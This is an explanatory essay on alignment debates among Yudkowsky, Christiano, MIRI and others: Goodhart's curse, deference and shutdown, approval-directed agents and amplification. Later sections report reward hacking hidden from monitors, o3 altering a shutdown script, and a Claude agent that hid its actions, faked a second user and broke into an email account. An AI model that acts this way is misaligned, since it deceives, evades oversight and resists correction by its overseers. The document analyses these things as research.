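*Goodhart's Curse* gives the most general reason to expect these failures. Yudkowsky coined the name for a combination of two older ideas. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines a worse guide to their productivity. The optimiser's curse is that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value has probably overestimated it.

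Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all truly worth 0. Its estimates are unbiased, but each has a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which on average is about 2.5, even though the plan is worth 0. With 10,000 such plans, the highest estimate averages about 3.9, so a wider search makes the error larger.

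In this example the agent only gets less than it expected. The agent does real harm if the bad plans are also the hardest to judge. Yudkowsky imagines five plans worth 10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2, and five worth −20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 100. About nine times in ten, at least one bad plan will look better than all the good ones, so the agent will choose a bad plan.

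Let U be the goal that an AI's developers managed to give it, and V what they truly value. U may match V very well in ordinary situations. But the AI looks for the highest possible U, so even without ill will towards anyone, it tends to find the unusual situations in which U is much higher than V.

Random error does not always do this much harm. If the true values of the 100 plans vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking plan scores about 3.5 on average and is really worth about 1.8, which is much better than a plan chosen at random. Yudkowsky makes a similar point and admits that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse. A comment from Arbital, reposted under *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, suggested that the curse arises mostly when V depends on high-level features of the world. The smiley faces show how badly a particular error could turn out,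 but not that a real system would make errors of that kind.

A standard remedy for the optimiser's curse is to distrust very high estimates, especially uncertain ones. An agent that knew from the start that all 100 plans were worth about the same would not be fooled. Yudkowsky objects that this requires the agent to have accurate expectations about the plans and about its own errors, and that a wide enough search will also find the flaws in those expectations.

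### Asking for less

If the danger comes from searching hard for the best outcome, developers could give the AI a limited task instead. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, uses the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling the universe with pink cars. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn new subjects as people do. Bostrom called a system that carries out limited orders a "genie", and one that pursues long-term goals by itself a "sovereign". According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a genie may be safer because it can ask its users questions before and during a task, and because it does not need to be as powerful as possible.

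A genie gives its users a continuing opportunity to misuse it. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky also advised listing the problems of sovereigns first, though he thought sovereigns might be impossibly hard to build in practice. He believed that people who start with genies may overlook some of the problems.

The cauldron example shows that limiting a task does not by itself limit the effort an AI puts into it. The proposed answer is mild optimisation. A mild optimiser asked to paint one car pink would paint it adequately and stop, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points to Jessica Taylor's quantilizers as a key contribution. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth. This makes it at most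 ten times as likely to choose any given plan as if it picked at random from the whole collection. If one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster, the quantilizer's chance of picking a disastrous plan is at most one in 100,000. This protection depends on the original collection being reasonably safe.

A low-impact AI would prefer plans with few effects, even on many things that nobody particularly cares about. If its tasks were also limited, it would have no reason to keep acquiring resources. But Yudkowsky knew of no formula that plausibly measured impact in the intended sense. He also pointed out that an AI can misinterpret an order without having a large effect on the world. A related proposal is to let an AI use only plans similar to ones that people have already approved, which replaces a growing list of bans with a list of permissions. Each of these ideas needs a definition of "mild",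 "impact" or "similar", and Goodhart's curse applies to mistakes in that definition.

Corrigibility is meant to let developers correct the mistakes that remain. Yudkowsky considered it an unnatural property for an agent to have, while Christiano was more hopeful about achieving it. The hard part is to make the AI reason about itself as its developers do, as something unfinished that may be wrong in ways it cannot see.

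### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's *Fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty about its goal would lead an AI to accept being shut down only while it cannot work out that goal for itself. Developers could tell an AI to pursue whatever people truly want, without saying what that is. If they then reached for the off-switch, the AI might conclude that they knew something it did not, and let them press it.

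*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on Scott Alexander's newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, uses office supplies to explain the problem. An AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts to make blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. This rules out blue paperclips, leaving red paperclips and yellow staples. Suppose the AI scores 1 for fully achieving the right goal and 0 for achieving the wrong one, and that people left to themselves would achieve 70% of what the AI could.

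| What the AI can do | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Let people switch it off and carry on themselves | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | Almost 1 |

Without the option to learn first and then act, the AI would accept shutdown. It would have even more reason to accept if it had a million possible goals to choose between, because its own guess would almost certainly be wrong. To compare deferring with learning first, let pᵢ be the probability that goal i is the right one, hᵢ what people would achieve under that goal, and aᵢ the most the AI could achieve. Deferring is worth the sum of pᵢhᵢ, and learning first and then acting is worth the sum of pᵢaᵢ. A very capable AI can achieve at least as much as people under every goal, so the second sum is never smaller. If learning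 takes few enough resources, the AI does better by refusing to defer. It may also resist shutdown before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will want to be running later.

This would do no harm if the AI always learned the right goal. But its developers have to define how human behaviour or brains reveal what people want, and may get this wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that is still uncertain takes notice when people tell it not to kill the cat, because what they say is evidence about its goal. Later it scans a human brain in complete detail and concludes that, by its definition, people most want heroin. Because it already knows everything about the brain that is relevant under that definition, it learns nothing new when people shout at it to stop.

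Yudkowsky considers several ways to save the scheme. Developers could try to make the AI believe that it can't learn its goal by observing people. But the AI defers because it believes that people's behaviour follows the right goal, so their behaviour must be evidence of what that goal is. Developers could instead suppose that people do things that are good under every goal the AI still considers possible, which would reveal nothing about which goal is right. The AI could then probably find actions that are even better under all of them. Finally, developers could give the AI an uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, but it would then act as if the average of the possible goals were its fixed goal.

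An AI that had learned everything it could would still defer only if it believed that its reasoning about its goal goes wrong even when it takes this fact into account. Yudkowsky compared this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor has told someone that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. He hoped that theories able to handle the puzzle might help with corrigibility, but he had no solution.

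### Russell's reply

The scheme resembles "assistance games", which Russell's group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had developed. In an assistance game, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to learn from what the person does. For example, a babysitting robot programmed only to take the children to the park on Saturdays would try to do so even if the park were on fire. If the robot were playing an assistance game, it would infer from the mother barricading the door that she wanted the children to stay home, and it would stop trying to take them out.

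Alexander asked Russell about Yudkowsky's argument. Russell thought it misunderstood the proposal, because an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned the true goal zero probability from the start. While it remained uncertain, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He referred to an analysis in which a machine can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person switch it off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and the person knows which. Acting is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Announcing the plan is worth 5 on average, because the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one. The machine therefore prefers to let the person decide unless it is certain what the decision will be.

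Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. His argument is compatible with Russell's. The machine in Russell's example gains 5 by leaving the decision to a person because the person has information the machine lacks. Once the machine thinks it has nothing more to learn, it gains nothing by asking.

Russell also argued that a small error would not matter much, because if the AI's final goal gave people 99.9% of the benefit they could have had, they would still be far better off than by their own efforts. This is true if people lose little from the error, but Goodhart's curse is a reason to doubt that a small error in the rule for learning people's preferences would cause only a small loss. Yudkowsky expected every rule that anyone could currently state to end up far from human values. He accepted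 that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, and so is easier to find. He added that even a perfect rule would only produce a good sovereign, not an AI that let people correct it.

Alexander did not feel qualified to judge between them, but thought they disagreed mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Yudkowsky has the better argument on the narrower question of corrigibility, because an AI that is uncertain about human preferences defers to people only while it expects to learn from them. How much this matters depends on how well methods of learning values turn out to work, and neither side could show how well they would.

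### One idea to a page

Arbital's format made it easier to see what each claim depended on. *Edge instantiation* lists its assumptions under separate headings: the orthogonality thesis and the claim that human values are too complex to specify briefly. A reader who rejected either one knew which article to dispute, and comments appeared below the idea they addressed. In an ordinary essay, Yudkowsky would have had to defend the assumptions again or hope readers accepted them. He also gave each problem a short name, so other researchers could refer to it without explaining it again.

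Readers found it harder to follow the whole argument. One commenter on *Advanced agent properties* was "quite confused about what order to read things in", could not remember what one of the terms meant and had trouble finding it on Google. They also guessed that the words in brackets would later become links. Several articles were unfinished. *Edge instantiation* has notes marking where readers would enter a probability for each conclusion, but the feature is missing. Soares and Fallenstein's report had presented MIRI's case in order, whereas Yudkowsky's readers had to piece his together from articles that often repeated the same examples. When LessWrong republished the articles, its team chose about twenty, put them in order and paid test readers to comment on the selection.

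The separate pages also made it easy to miss how the probabilities combine. A reader might find each article fairly convincing and still doubt the conclusion, because it depends on most of them being right about the same system.

### Do trained networks maximise anything?

Nearly all the examples feature an agent with a definite goal that it tries to achieve as fully as possible. Developers adjust a modern neural network over many rounds of training to produce better-scoring outputs, rather than writing a goal into it, and nobody can simply read off what it has learned to pursue. Large language models also usually understand what a person means by "fill the cauldron", so the example looks dated.

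A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy* made an early version of this objection. Yudkowsky calls him Paul, and he was almost certainly Christiano. He agreed that adding penalties to a badly chosen goal was hopeless, and took this as a reason not to build AI with explicit goals at all. He thought AI researchers who dismissed such problems might expect advanced systems to work differently. A commenter on *Advanced agent properties* complained that Yudkowsky switched between extremely powerful agents and systems that were better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

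Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the real question was whether advanced systems would search a wide range of options for the one that maximised something. He expected they would, even if they followed Christiano's plan of choosing the actions that a human overseer would approve of. His arguments do not always assume that an AI has an explicit goal. *Instrumental convergence* suggests that an AI could learn to seek computing power because training had rewarded behaviour that led to more of it. *Advanced agent properties* points out that natural selection produced people, who make plans, although it had none itself.

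More recently, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argued that, whatever the learning method, a trained system will always differ from its intended objective because of limits in what it can represent, how much data it has and how well training works. Without a mathematical description of these differences, nobody can tell in advance which will become serious under strong optimisation.

These answers support Goodhart's curse better than instrumental convergence. If training rewards a flawed score, a network can learn to exploit the flaw without long-term plans. To resist shutdown for the reasons Yudkowsky gave, it would also have to care about some future result and understand that shutdown would prevent it. As for the cauldron, a system can understand an instruction and still pursue something else, as the orthogonality thesis implies.

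### Two predictions and the models of 2025

Researchers have seen something close to the nearest unblocked strategy in trained networks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could fail. The model often wrote out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to keep them out of its written reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate. This matches the pattern of the heroin story, except that the model did not have to plan its way around the penalty, because training found a high-scoring behaviour that the penalty did not cover.

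The evidence on shutdown is harder to interpret. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models altered the shutdown program to continue. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs even though it was told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that o3 complied when told clearly that shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that o3 was responding to conflicting instructions and had no strong drive to keep running.

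Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that machine learning systems were not yet capable of this kind of behaviour, and by 2025 some of them clearly were. It is less clear whether they did it for the reason he gave. A model might interfere with a shutdown in order to finish its task, because it predicts that it can't do so once it is off. It might also do so because training rewarded it for getting past obstacles to a correct answer, which is closer to the second route that *Instrumental convergence* describes.

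## What did Paul Christiano and MIRI's researchers disagree about, and where did they argue it?

Paul Christiano accepted much of what Yudkowsky argued on Arbital, including that a highly capable AI system could have almost any goal and that patching a badly chosen goal would not make the system safe. He disagreed with MIRI about what to do next. MIRI wanted a better theory of reasoning before anyone built such a system. Christiano expected companies to build AI with whatever methods worked best, and looked for ways to make those systems do what their users wanted.

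Until 2017 Christiano was a doctoral student in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. He then went to OpenAI, as he told the podcast AXRP (2021). He published his ideas mostly on two blogs. Ordinary Ideas covered many subjects, and in 2012 he proposed there that an AI's goal be defined indirectly, as whatever a person would decide after thinking for a very long time in a simulated environment. His Medium blog, first called AI Control and later AI Alignment, was only about making AI systems safe, and the Future of Life Institute supported it with a grant. He copied many of its posts to Arbital, where the index page *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists 41 of them. He was also a member of the IAFF.

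### Can self-improvement wait?

MIRI treated ensuring that an AI keeps the same goal when it rewrites itself as a central problem, because the Löbian obstacle stops an agent that relies on proof from fully trusting its own reasoning or a successor's. In late 2014, Christiano argued in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that people could leave this problem to the AI.

Suppose an AI that shares people's values and estimates things as well as they do is considering whether to build a successor. It can estimate how much good the successor would do as it estimates anything else, without consistently guessing too high or too low. It will therefore build the successor when doing so is worthwhile. It does not need a special theory of self-trust, and people don't have one either. They trust their own judgement to the extent that experience has shown it to be reliable.

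Christiano went on to answer several reasons for thinking the problem urgent, though he had not seen anyone set them out in much detail:

- Small risks might add up over a long series of changes. He thought there would be tens of important changes at most, because ten improvements of 30% each already make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the original design work is obsolete.
- A bug might change what the AI was trying to achieve and then give the AI a reason to hide it. Christiano thought such bugs would be rare, because the program would have to go on working almost exactly as intended. Older versions of the system could also watch newer ones at work.
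- A careful AI might be so slow to change itself that careless competitors overtook it. The AI could do the necessary research when it needed to, he replied, and people would save little time by starting early.
- An AI that wrongly rejected some valid form of reasoning might build successors that rejected it too. Christiano expected any good reasoner to adopt whatever forms of reasoning led to correct predictions.

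Christiano regarded self-trust as a special case of logical uncertainty. He thought an agent should treat its own opinions like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that other facts can outweigh. For example, if it learns that it gives a probability of 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", it can see that the sentence is true and change its mind. In 2016 MIRI's logical induction, a general theory of logical uncertainty, solved many of MIRI's open problems about self-trust, which supported part of Christiano's position.

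But his argument assumes an AI that already shares people's values, which is most of what alignment research is trying to achieve. Without that assumption, much depends on testing, and Christiano is now less confident about tests. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which he said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour.

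### Approval instead of goals

Christiano published his alternative to an AI with goals at about the same time. *Approval directed agents* describes a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate each available option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest predicted rating. Hugh rarely has to give an actual rating.

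In chess, an agent with the goal of winning plays the moves most likely to win, even if nobody can see why they are good. Arthur instead plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, so he can play no better than the weaker of the two. Christiano suggested several ways to raise this limit. Hugh could be imagined deliberating with powerful computers, assistants and plenty of time. Hugh could also rate much smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next. Arthur could then help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

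The system also depends on how Hugh gives ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur comes to a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Hugh should instead make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome is, for example by giving 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for an unnecessary detour and 0 for a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's is now higher, so Arthur takes the detour.

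Christiano argued mainly that mistakes would do less harm with this design. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would act carelessly too, and people would soon notice. But an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error and work against anyone who tried to fix it.

One good objection to this was that Arthur might need parts that pursue goals of their own to predict Hugh's ratings well. Christiano proposed that Arthur choose even his internal steps, such as which calculations to perform, by whether Hugh would approve of them. Christiano thought an agent built this way would not try to exploit Hugh's mistakes. He was not sure that anyone could build one, and called whether it was possible probably the most important question to investigate next.

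Another objection is that Arthur is still maximizing a score when he looks for the action with the highest predicted rating, so by Goodhart's curse he may choose the action that Hugh would misjudge most badly. IssaRice collects several criticisms of this kind in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One critic considers the reply that Hugh would disapprove of such a search, and objects that this means little until someone specifies mathematically what Arthur does instead.

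Christiano conceded that the design would not help if developers built agents by trying out many candidates and keeping those that scored well. An agent chosen like this might earn approval in tests and do something else later, just as people do not reliably have as many children as they can, even though evolution selected them for reproduction. He thought developers were unlikely to build a whole AI system this way.

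Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the argument in comments on Arbital, where Yudkowsky was working on AI that carries out limited tasks. Yudkowsky treated avoiding side effects and not trying too hard as separate research problems. Christiano wanted the AI to learn nearly all of this from people. If a user asked the AI to paint all cars pink, it would treat the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the AI would learn to avoid such plans. Christiano thought they disagreed mainly about how easy this would be to learn.

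Later AI systems have supported Christiano's distinction more than his forecast. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and so resembles Hugh's ratings of single actions. But developers also train agents to achieve results. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's account of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to support its request and broke into the maintainer's email. Hardly any overseer would have approved of those steps individually. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can. This is much closer to the method he had hoped developers would avoid.

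### Machine learning or a new theory

MIRI stated its side of the broader dispute in autumn 2016, in a fundraising post on the EA Forum. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, was pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed methods with a firmer theoretical basis than the machine learning of the time had. He thought that only a small fraction of all possible smarter-than-human systems could be aligned, and that an even smaller fraction would actually be aligned. MIRI wanted to help make sure that the first general AI systems were ones that could be aligned, and expected other researchers to be better suited to the work that remained.

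Soares thought that a highly capable system would get much of its power from reasoning and planning, so its developers would need to understand how it did this and how its reasoning related to the task they had set. He admitted that he had given no argument for this view and said he planned to write more about it. Besides its work on new methods, MIRI had begun a research agenda for a less hopeful case, in which little time was left and advanced AI worked much like existing deep learning.

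In early 2017 Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, posted the fullest account of the disagreement on the IAFF. She listed eighteen intuitions. Both sides shared four of them, including the claim that AI systems would by default seek resources and deceive their operators. Six supported MIRI's approach and eight supported Christiano's. By "MIRI" she meant the similar views of Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, and she had checked the reasons for MIRI's approach with Soares.

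The case for MIRI's approach starts from the idea that finding the algorithm behind a confusing question often makes the question clear. A program that searches a tree of chess moves does roughly what people do when they deliberately plan ahead, so its programmers can explain why it chose a move. A neural network trained to predict mathematical results may predict well, but its developers still won't understand how to reason about unproved statements, because the answer is somewhere inside the network. Developers who can't explain why an AI reasons as it does have little basis for thinking that it is aligned.

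Christiano doubted that a few safety researchers could outdo the rest of the field at building capable AI, so a safe system they built from a special theory would probably be weaker than its rivals. He preferred to take each method the field was using and look for a safe version that was capable for the same reason. If a method worked by training a network to score well, for example, he wanted researchers to look for a score that also rewarded alignment. He expected them either to succeed or to find a clear reason why they could not. Such a reason would also be useful because it might persuade other developers that the method needed special care. He also suspected that intelligence was as untidy as biology, in which case MIRI might never find its theory. Taylor thought the success of deep learning was some evidence of this untidiness.

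Taylor found that Christiano and MIRI's researchers had come closer together on one question, how to handle problems whose answers people cannot check. Machine learning works best when people can check the answers, which for her meant that someone could score them with less than about two weeks' work. Nobody can score a prediction about the year 2100 that way. People can reason about things they cannot check, such as distant galaxies, by using rules learned elsewhere. A blind search for agents that do well on small problems might produce one that has learned such rules, but the agent might also have aims of its own. Christiano mostly agreed that this was a serious difficulty and favoured theoretical work on it, though of a rather different kind from MIRI's.

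Taylor remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach and thought the two programmes might complement each other. If his failed, she expected it would be because finding one good AI design is far easier than finding a safe counterpart for every dangerous one. This is a better criticism than the general complaint that neural networks are opaque, because it addresses the ambitious part of Christiano's proposal.

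### What alignment would cost

Taylor's post drew a long discussion, mostly between Christiano and Wei Dai, who was more pessimistic than either side. Dai expected an aligned AI to be more complicated than an unaligned one, and therefore more expensive to design, maintain and protect from attack.

Christiano accepted that alignment would take extra work, but hoped this work would grow more slowly than the project. If it grew with the square root of the project's size, a project of 100 units would need 10 more for alignment, or 10%, while one of 10,000 units would need 100 more, or 1%. If it stayed at 10% however large the project became, careless developers would keep their advantage. He had seen no strong argument for either pattern, and did not see why the extra work should total around 100% rather than 1%.

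Christiano also had a possible counterexample to his own programme. A translation system might build a model of how people judge translations, then search for the translation that the model scored highest. This is an effective way to use a model of a person, but the search would also find translations that the model wrongly scored highly. He thought this might be an insurmountable obstacle and might show that his most ambitious goal was impossible.

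Dai also pointed out that combining safe versions of two methods might not produce a safe system. Christiano planned to make each method safe first, and then the combinations that developers were likely to use. Another participant asked whether anyone could have reason to trust a superintelligent system without a mathematical theory of why it was safe. Christiano could imagine trusting a system that was intelligent only because it imitated an intelligent person. The participant replied that such a system would have only human ability. This was a fair reply, and it shows how much Christiano's programme depended on exceeding human ability without losing what made the imitation trustworthy.

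Dai also worried that people may need to answer hard philosophical questions about what is valuable before they can use great power well, and that an AI might lead them to false answers. Taylor offered a thought experiment in which an AI keeps a group of people safe in a sealed place for 100 years, gathers resources in the meantime, and then does what they decide. Christiano argued that the AI would only have to understand what it means for people to be secure and in control, without solving any problems in ethics. Dai doubted that anyone could keep the place secure, or that 100 years would be enough.

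### People consulting copies of themselves

Christiano proposed a way for a system to grow more capable than its overseers, now known as amplification. In its ideal form, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that can answer other questions. The machine gives whatever answer the same person would give with the help of the same machine. He called this ideal form HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

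A small example shows how it works. Suppose the person can add only two numbers at a time, and someone asks for the sum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6:

1. The person asks one copy for the sum of the first four numbers and another copy for the sum of the last four.
2. The first copy asks two further copies for 3 + 1 and 4 + 1. They answer 4 and 5, so the first copy answers 9.
3. The second copy asks two more for 5 + 9 and 2 + 6. They answer 14 and 8, so the second copy answers 22.
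4. The person adds 9 and 22 and answers 31.

Seven people have each done one addition they fully understood, and together answered a question none of them could have answered alone. With three more levels, the same method would add 64 numbers. Christiano hoped it would also work for planning, research and judging whether an AI's proposal was safe.

Nobody could hire enough people to do this for every question, so training has to replace most of them. Developers first train an AI to answer as one person would. They then give the person several copies of the AI to consult, and as a team they can answer harder questions. Developers train a new AI to give the team's answers quickly and without the person, and the person consults copies of this new AI in the next round. In the example, the first AI can add two numbers, the second can add four, and the third can add eight.

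People do not have to check everything the AI does. Taylor's summary describes a person who spends a day reviewing a decision that an AI made in a second. If the AI makes one decision every second, a single reviewer could examine one in 86,400. This is enough only if the AI can tell which decisions it is unsure about.

An obvious difficulty is that errors accumulate. If each person in the example adds correctly 99% of the time, all seven additions are right about 93% of the time. A sum of 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions, and the chance that all are right is about 1 in 29,000. Asking five copies to do each addition and taking the majority answer raises that chance to about 99%, but only if the copies make different mistakes. Copies of the same person are likely to share misunderstandings, and copies of the same AI may share a bad aim.

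Another objection, which Yudkowsky made in 2018, is that good parts need not make a good whole. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following rules. That person might order dinner without having any say in what was ordered. Similarly, well-meaning people who each carry out one small step could together produce reasoning that none of them understands, and their good intentions would have no effect on it. Addition avoids this problem because everyone knows what the numbers are for. A plan for running a company, for example, is much harder to break up so that every helper can still recognise a harmful plan.

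A commenter under Taylor's post raised the related concern that people with one day to think about what matters may reach different conclusions from people with ten years, and that adding more people with one day each might not correct the difference.

Yudkowsky also doubted that training could produce a close enough imitation. Christiano expected more computing power, or further rounds of the same process, to remove the differences between an AI that mostly does what people want and one that does exactly that. Yudkowsky thought that if this were true, generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for making networks imitate data, would have worked reliably within six months of their invention. But these networks were particularly unstable to train, so their problems are weak evidence about other kinds of imitation. His objection about parts and wholes is harder to answer, because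 it would apply even if every imitation were perfect.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Amplification would be safer if each AI helped to correct faults in the next. Christiano suggested in 2014 that an approval-directed agent would look for flaws in its own design if its overseer wanted it to. In a 2017 post on his blog, he made the broader claim that corrigibility is a wide target. He argued that an AI that is roughly trying to help its users will know that they want to learn about its faults and fix them, even if it is wrong about many of their other wishes, and will therefore help them make it more corrigible.

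Yudkowsky thought corrigibility was a narrow target, since almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist change. He also thought a fault in an AI might be in the very part that is supposed to recognise faults. His argument about fully updated deference was that uncertainty about people's wishes would not make an AI defer to them permanently.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether developers could count on an AI's errors shrinking from one generation to the next. Suppose an AI starts with 10 units of error and each new generation adds 1 unit. If each generation also removes half of the error it inherits, the total falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. If each generation instead increases the inherited error by half, the total rises to 16, then 25, then 38.5. Christiano expected the first pattern as long as the AI started out reasonably close to what people wanted. Yudkowsky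 expected the second, or thought that the region in which errors shrink was too small for developers to hit reliably.

Christiano's claim is also narrower than it may seem. Dai objected that an AI is hardly safe if it passes on hostile messages that lead its user to false conclusions. Christiano was willing to call such an AI "benign", meaning only that it was not actively working towards something bad. He compared it to a window, which is benign but will not protect anyone from a sight that drives them mad.

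The OpenAI model that learned to hide its plans to cheat is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since correcting it made its remaining faults harder to see. But this didn't test Christiano's proposal, because researchers had trained the model to get high scores on tests, not to help an overseer find its faults.

### Following the argument

A newcomer who wanted to follow all five disputes would have needed to look in many places.

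| Question | Main places | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Can self-improvement wait? | Christiano's Medium blog, copied to Arbital | 2014 |
| Should AI seek approval instead of pursuing goals? | Christiano's Medium blog; comments on Arbital | 2014–16 |
| Can anyone align ordinary machine learning systems? | EA Forum; IAFF | 2016–17 |
| Does amplification preserve good intentions? | Christiano's Medium blog; IAFF; LessWrong | 2016–18 |
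| Is corrigibility a broad target? | Arbital; Christiano's Medium blog; LessWrong | 2015–18 |

Even Dai, who had known the subject and the people for years, lost track of their positions. When Dai wrote about Christiano's views on the IAFF, Christiano had recently said in a blog reply that he had become more pessimistic, and Dai did not know what he had concluded since. Dai also described MIRI as planning to have its first advanced AI work out humanity's values, but another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky now preferred that the first one be a limited AI. Dai had noticed this once and forgotten it, and thought Yudkowsky had never written down why he changed his mind.

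Much of the argument happened offline. Dai, who found it strange that so few people had commented on Christiano's ideas, asked to attend future MIRI workshops in case the discussion was happening there. Taylor could write her summary because she had talked at length with Christiano, Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, but other readers had to rely on her account.

Each side also answered arguments that the other had not written down properly. In 2014 Christiano replied to a case for stable self-improvement that he had never seen in full. Two years later Soares was still promising to give the argument for MIRI's view of machine learning. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky had not understood, or had not thought deeply about, what happens when developers use reinforcement learning to teach AI systems how to think.

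The scattered discussion made these gaps harder to notice, but it probably isn't why the disagreement lasted. Christiano and Dai had their longest exchange in a single thread, and Christiano still said more than once that they were going round in circles. AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and not yet precise. In 2021 MIRI hosted long written conversations between its researchers and critics, including Christiano, and published them in full. A single venue would have saved readers a lot of searching, but to settle anything the two sides would also have needed testable predictions, and they had few in 2017.

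### Later positions

MIRI's side has become more pessimistic, and Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) pointed to AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control and hacked other companies. Christiano, whom Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) calls a longstanding believer in gradual progress and safe AI, has moved towards them. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In his Toronto lectures that November, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports him saying that it would be "something like a coin flip"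 if development continued as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. In 2014 he thought people could safely leave the problem of self-improvement to AI, but he now wants developers to slow down because they may have to leave it to AI.

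## What did AI Impacts publish, and how did its method differ from a forum's?

Christiano and MIRI's researchers often disagreed about questions that evidence could help answer, such as how suddenly new technologies improve. Christiano and Katja Grace, a part-time MIRI researcher, founded AI Impacts in 2014 to gather that evidence. In January 2015, Muehlhauser (2015) announced in *An improved "AI Impacts" website* that a donor had given MIRI money to move the project's first pages to a sturdier site.

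MIRI called AI Impacts independent, but it handled much of the project's money and published its own new research on AI strategy there. In 2015 MIRI recorded $80,480 in donations earmarked for AI Impacts, about 5% of all the contributions it received, and a $49,310 grant for the project from the Future of Life Institute. AI Impacts published 31 articles and 27 blog posts that year, on subjects such as the range of human intelligence and the cost of computing, and MIRI publicised them in its newsletters.

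### One question to a page

AI Impacts' blog posts were dated and signed, like forum posts. Its articles were permanent pages, each about a single question or body of evidence, which the researchers meant to keep updating as new evidence and objections came in. AI Impacts described public discussion of its subjects as fragmented and not very credible. It wanted to help AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers, few of whom would read through old threads.

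On the IAFF, someone who wanted to know whether the proof-length conjecture was true had to find the post, its revision and the counterexamples. A standing page puts the current answer at the top, and corrections replace mistakes. But readers see less of how the answer changed, and the page can go out of date if nobody revises it. AI Impacts also had researchers whose job was to write the pages, so unlike Arbital, it did not depend on volunteers.

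AI Impacts divided the question of when AI will match people at everything into smaller ones, because it was too large for one page. These included how fast computing gets cheaper, how much computing a brain does and what experts have predicted. AI Impacts also made a page from old predictions that MIRI had collected some years before. Grace then asked in a blog post why researchers who work on general AI expect it so soon.

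Besides reading, AI Impacts interviewed AI researchers at length, as Grace (2015) described in an update that November. She wanted detailed answers from at least one person to questions that many people might misunderstand in a survey. Two former software engineers, John Salvatier and Stephanie Zolayvar, had joined to try out research. Salvatier helped with the interviews, and Zolayvar made sense of the notes and moved to Arbital the following spring.

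### The price of a brain's worth of computing

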